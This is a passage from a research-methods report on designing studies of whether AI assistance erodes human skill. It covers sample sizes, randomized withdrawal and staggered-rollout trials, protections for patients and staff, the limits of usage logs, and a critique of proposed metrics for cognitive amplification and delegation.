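But procedures by the same clinician are not independent, because some clinicians find more adenomas than others. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between clinicians. A value of 0.02 sounds negligible, but at these rates it means that clinicians' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points, as much as the fall the study is looking for. If each clinician does 40 procedures, the required number rises by a factor of

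1 + (40 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.78

Each group then needs about 1,450 procedures, from 36 or 37 clinicians. Adding clinicians helps more than having the same clinicians do more procedures. If each clinician did 100 procedures, each group would still need about 25 clinicians, and it would need at least 17 however many procedures each clinician did.

The Polish study had 19 endoscopists and the Norwegian study had 13. Both compared endoscopists with their own earlier performance. This removes stable differences between clinicians, so this calculation doesn't apply to the two studies directly, but clinicians may still differ in how they react to the software. A good trial would measure everybody first and then randomly choose who gets the tool.

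Smaller effects need far larger studies. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% would take about 3,400 procedures per group, before allowing for differences between clinicians. A single hospital can't run a study that large, so hospitals would have to agree on a measure and pool their results.

### Whether reliance leads to more reliance

Wu and colleagues randomly varied the price of help with logic puzzles, which offers a starting point for testing H5. But help was unavailable in the last part of their experiment, so they couldn't see whether people who had learned less would ask for more help. The difference in price also had only a weak effect on how often people asked for help.

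A stronger test would last several months and vary the wait for help more widely. Each month, investigators would take a short unaided test, estimate their chance of solving a typical case alone, and then work with software they could consult. In randomly chosen months, some would get help immediately, while others would wait five minutes. The next month, everyone would face the same short wait. H5 predicts that those who had just had immediate help would do worse on the unaided test, or feel less able to work alone, and would then ask for help more often.

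The main threat to this test is that people may keep asking for help out of habit, even if their skill and confidence haven't changed. Researchers should therefore also test separately whether low skill and confidence lead people to rely on the system, by giving a random group extra unaided practice. If the practice improves their skill and confidence but they ask for just as much help as before, low skill was probably not the reason they relied on the system.

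Records of the help people received may also fail to show how much they wanted. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. In ten of the rounds, participants who wanted a personal AI's recommendation had to enter a code within a time limit to get it. Someone who tried and failed would look independent in a record of advice received. However, all participants completed the parts of the experiment in the same order, so practice could explain changes between parts. A test of H5 should vary the order.

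### One system, several systems or none

To test H6, researchers would assign whole teams to share one system, use several, or use none. The simplest measure is how often one member's mistake is also made by a randomly chosen teammate. This is better than counting shared mistakes, because that count would be lower for a more accurate team simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity should change as more people adopt a system. They define diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen pieces of work. In its simplest version, this is the probability that two people give different answers. If a share x of the population uses the system, then

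diversity = (1 − x)² × N + x² × U + 2x(1 − x) × B

where N is the diversity among non-users, U the diversity among users, and B the average dissimilarity between a user and a non-user. The three terms cover the three kinds of pair one could draw.

With invented values of N = 0.9, U = 0.5 and B = 0.9, diversity is 0.9 before anyone has the system, 0.8 when half the population uses it and 0.5 when everyone does. Only a quarter of the loss has occurred by the time half the population uses the system. An organisation that gives a tool to half its staff and checks the overall variety of their work could therefore seriously underestimate how much variety it will lose when the rest get the tool. The formula also assumes that people who don't use the system aren't influenced by those who do, which is more realistic online than in an office.

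Nguyen and colleagues had people write short stories and propose hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Some worked alone, some edited an AI draft, and some had the AI finish their own drafts. The AI also produced answers by itself, to represent users who copy. Quality generally rose with adoption and diversity fell, most steeply in the copying condition. More diversity remained when people could work through ideas with the AI in more detail and the AI used more varied models and personas.

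Variety is valuable in stories, but having twelve theories about the retired man's payments isn't better than having one correct theory. In the guessing games in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), an average of 86% of the words guessed in a game were unique when people worked alone, compared with 58% in mixed groups of people and AI and 37% with AI only. But diversity also fell from round to round in the mixed and human-only groups, probably because their guesses were getting closer to the target. Where the right answer is known, researchers should count shared correct answers and shared mistakes separately.

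"Several systems" can also mean either that each person consults several advisers or that each team member has a different one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment of the first kind, in which people received advice from one, three or five AI advisers on each of 50 tasks. This tests how people respond when advisers agree or disagree. A team whose members all see the same five opinions may still converge, so a test of H6 also needs teams in which each member has a different adviser. Even then, using different advisers may do little to prevent convergence if they make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found similar creative output across different language models. Before starting, the researchers should run each system alone on the cases and measure how much their errors overlap.

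### Trials in a working organisation

Laboratory experiments can test most of the hypotheses, but only workplace studies can show whether professionals lose skills over the years. In randomized withdrawal, the organisation switches the system off for randomly chosen people, days or cases. Without random choice, the aided and unaided cases often differ in other ways. For example, if fraud software gives no score when it is unsure, the unaided cases are harder. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) randomized which tasks the system gave no advice on, to measure how the missing advice affected people's acceptance of the remaining advice, separately from any rule about when a system should abstain.

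People may refuse to work without the system, though. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in a study of 57 software developers. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds developers up.

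This would be even more damaging in a study of lost skill, because the people who have lost the most may be the most reluctant to work unaided. METR suggests shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, or assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, though it expects the last option to make people even more reluctant to join. A bank has an advantage because it can randomly select cases from the queue before investigators see them.

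In a staggered introduction, every site gets the system, but a lottery decides when. Each month, researchers compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This would have helped in Poland, where the suspension of the screening programme affected all the centres at once. If the software had arrived at different centres on random dates several months apart, researchers could have separated its effect from that of the suspension. They must also measure unaided work at every site, or they will learn only about assisted performance. The comparison ends when the last site gets the system, so this design is poor at detecting losses that take years to appear.

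At the customer-support firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents got the assistant at different times, partly because training places and budget were limited, and managers chose who went first. A lottery would have cost the firm very little and would have prevented managers from favouring strong or struggling agents.

Scheduled unaided sessions are easier to organise. Everyone works without the system for, say, one day a month, and the organisation tracks the results. People may concentrate harder on test days, but researchers can use this to distinguish inattention from lost skill by announcing some sessions a week ahead and starting others without warning. Someone who has only become less attentive should do much better with notice, while someone who has forgotten how to recognise a scam probably won't recover the skill in a week. An organisation could also randomly assign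 half its staff to regular unaided days to test whether these days prevent skill loss, as van de Sande and colleagues hope.

Outages remove the system without anyone having to agree, but they are useful only if researchers have prepared for them. Before the first outage, researchers should decide which outcomes to measure and how long an outage must last to count. The software should record exactly who lost access and when. At the customer-support firm, outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and didn't affect every agent, and between 30% and 40% of chats received no suggestions even on normal days. Researchers should therefore compare agents who lost the system with agents working at the same time who had never used it. If both groups slow down, the customers were probably harder to help that day.

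### Protecting patients and staff

Switching off software that finds cancers could harm patients. In breast screening, a hospital can reduce this risk by showing the radiologist the software's result only after she has recorded her own. Researchers get an unaided reading, and the patient still benefits from the software. This is harder in colonoscopy because the camera has moved on by the time the endoscopist reports what she found, but a second clinician could watch the video with the software's markings and point out anything the endoscopist misses. Patients in the group that keeps the software could also be at risk, because if it erodes clinicians' skill, it would harm patients whenever it fails.

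Researchers shouldn't put deliberate errors into live cases. They can instead mix closed files with known outcomes into a day's work, if staff have agreed to this in advance. Staff must also consent in advance to surprise withdrawals of the decision support. Researchers can tell them that such days will occur, but not exactly when, because knowing the date would defeat the purpose.

Staff also face risks, because a low unaided score could keep someone from being promoted. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes rules for studies of students that would also suit studies of employees. People should be able to refuse to take part without a penalty, and the results should stay with the researchers, not with whoever grades or disciplines the participants. The researchers should keep the data for a limited time and never use it for important decisions about individuals. These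 rules would also improve the evidence, because employees who think their jobs depend on the unaided test have good reason to consult a chatbot on their phones.

### When the system changes during the study

Suppliers may replace a model several times during a two-year trial. A comparison group without the system controls for changes in the cases, but the measured effect will be an average over several versions. Researchers could freeze one version, though their results might then describe a tool that nobody uses any more. If they can't freeze it, they should record which version each person used. They could also randomize when different users receive each upgrade, so that each upgrade becomes a small staggered introduction.

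METR's studies of developers show how quickly such results can become outdated. In the first half of 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In the later study, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the tools have improved. But it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and lost many of the developers who expected most from AI, so the figures can't show how much the tools improved.

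Findings about a feature may hold for longer than findings about a product. If, with three successive models, hints lead to better unaided scores than finished answers, they will probably do so with the fourth. This is a good reason to compare styles of help within the same model, as the Turkish classroom experiment did, instead of only comparing people who have AI with people who don't. The second comparison is also becoming harder, because fewer people have never used a chatbot.

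### What usage records leave out

AI companies already hold records of millions of conversations, but expensive trials may still be necessary because the records don't test what people can do without AI. For this reason, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that the records can't close the stock–formation gap.

One example is the Anthropic Economic Index, built from over four million conversations with Anthropic's assistant. In an analysis that combined it with data on 670 American occupations, average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. So the records mostly concern skilled work. But they don't show whether a user is a senior lawyer saving time or a trainee who isn't learning to draft contracts, because both may type the same request and get the same document.

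Platforms with built-in tests are an exception. The paper cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on problems AI could solve after ChatGPT's release. They later did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that learning had improved.

The paper proposes a "bridge" study that would measure what each student could do at the start, then link students' conversations, with their consent, to supervised tests taken immediately, after a delay and on new problems. A pilot analysis of 181 students shows why the tests need careful design. Marks were much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

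Such a study would have to be large. The paper recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than the roughly 0.4 found in some trials, because people use chatbots in many ways and software will misclassify some conversations. For two equal groups, the usual sample-size formula gives about 100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.4, 390 for 0.2 and 1,570 for 0.1, before allowing for students who share a course.

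Even with thousands of students, the bridge study could show only whether people who delegate more learn less, not whether delegating causes this, because weaker students may delegate more from the start. The paper therefore pairs it with an experiment that randomly assigns the style of help. An AI company could go further by turning on a tutoring mode by default for a random half of consenting students and testing both halves a term later. Many students would switch it off, but comparing the two full halves would still be fair.

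### Metrics for amplification and delegation

To summarise these measurements, an organisation could use the four metrics that Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. The metrics are meant to distinguish tools that strengthen people's thinking from tools that replace it. They require scores on the same task for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

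| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index (CAI*) | (together − better of the two alone) ÷ better of the two alone |
| Dependency Ratio (D) | AI alone ÷ together |
| Human Reliance Index (HRI) | 1 − D |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate (HCDR) | change in the person's unaided score ÷ time |

In their example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly alone, the AI diagnoses 80%, and together they diagnose 92%. CAI* is 0.12 ÷ 0.80, or 0.15, so the pair does better than either the engineer or the AI alone. D is 0.80 ÷ 0.92, or 0.87, and HRI is 0.13. Di Santi and Florida suggest, as a rough guide, that a D between 0.8 and 1 means the AI dominates and there is a risk of delegation.

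CAI* is a sensible measure, similar to the comparison with "the better of the two" in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. But D doesn't measure dependence. Suppose another engineer diagnoses 92% of faults alone and never looks at the AI, so she still scores 92% when it is available. Her D is also 0.87, and under the guide's classification she would count as dominated by a system she ignores. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, D can never be lower than the AI's own accuracy, so any system that is right 90% of the time would count as dominant, however people used it.

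D is also redundant whenever the AI alone does better than the person alone, because it then equals 1 ÷ (1 + CAI*). HRI never adds information to D. On the bird photographs in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This gives a D of 0.81, which is in the AI-dominated range even though people were more accurate than the AI. Better measures of how much people depend on a system are how often they accept its wrong advice and how well they work without it.

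HCDR does measure unaided work, and is the most useful of the four, but it lacks a comparison group. Di Santi and Florida treat a rate of zero or more as a sign that a person's ability is safe, but the fraud trainees with the software had a positive HCDR because they gained 10 points, while those without it gained 20. HCDR can also wrongly suggest that ability has declined, since a clinician's detection rate can fall because her patients have changed. Subtracting the change in a randomly chosen comparison group would correct both errors and give −10 percentage points for the trainees with the software.

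Di Santi and Florida have tested the metrics only on simulated people. In 2,640 versions of their first model, no combination of person and AI did better than the AI or the person alone. This was inevitable because the model gave anyone who used the AI roughly the AI's own score. When they added a term that let human skill improve the joint result, CAI* was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs. The simulation can't show how often real people and systems amplify each other, or whether the proposed thresholds mean anything in practice. A trial that already includes an unaided test and a comparison group could calculate CAI* and the corrected drift with little extra work if it also ran the AI alone on the same cases.
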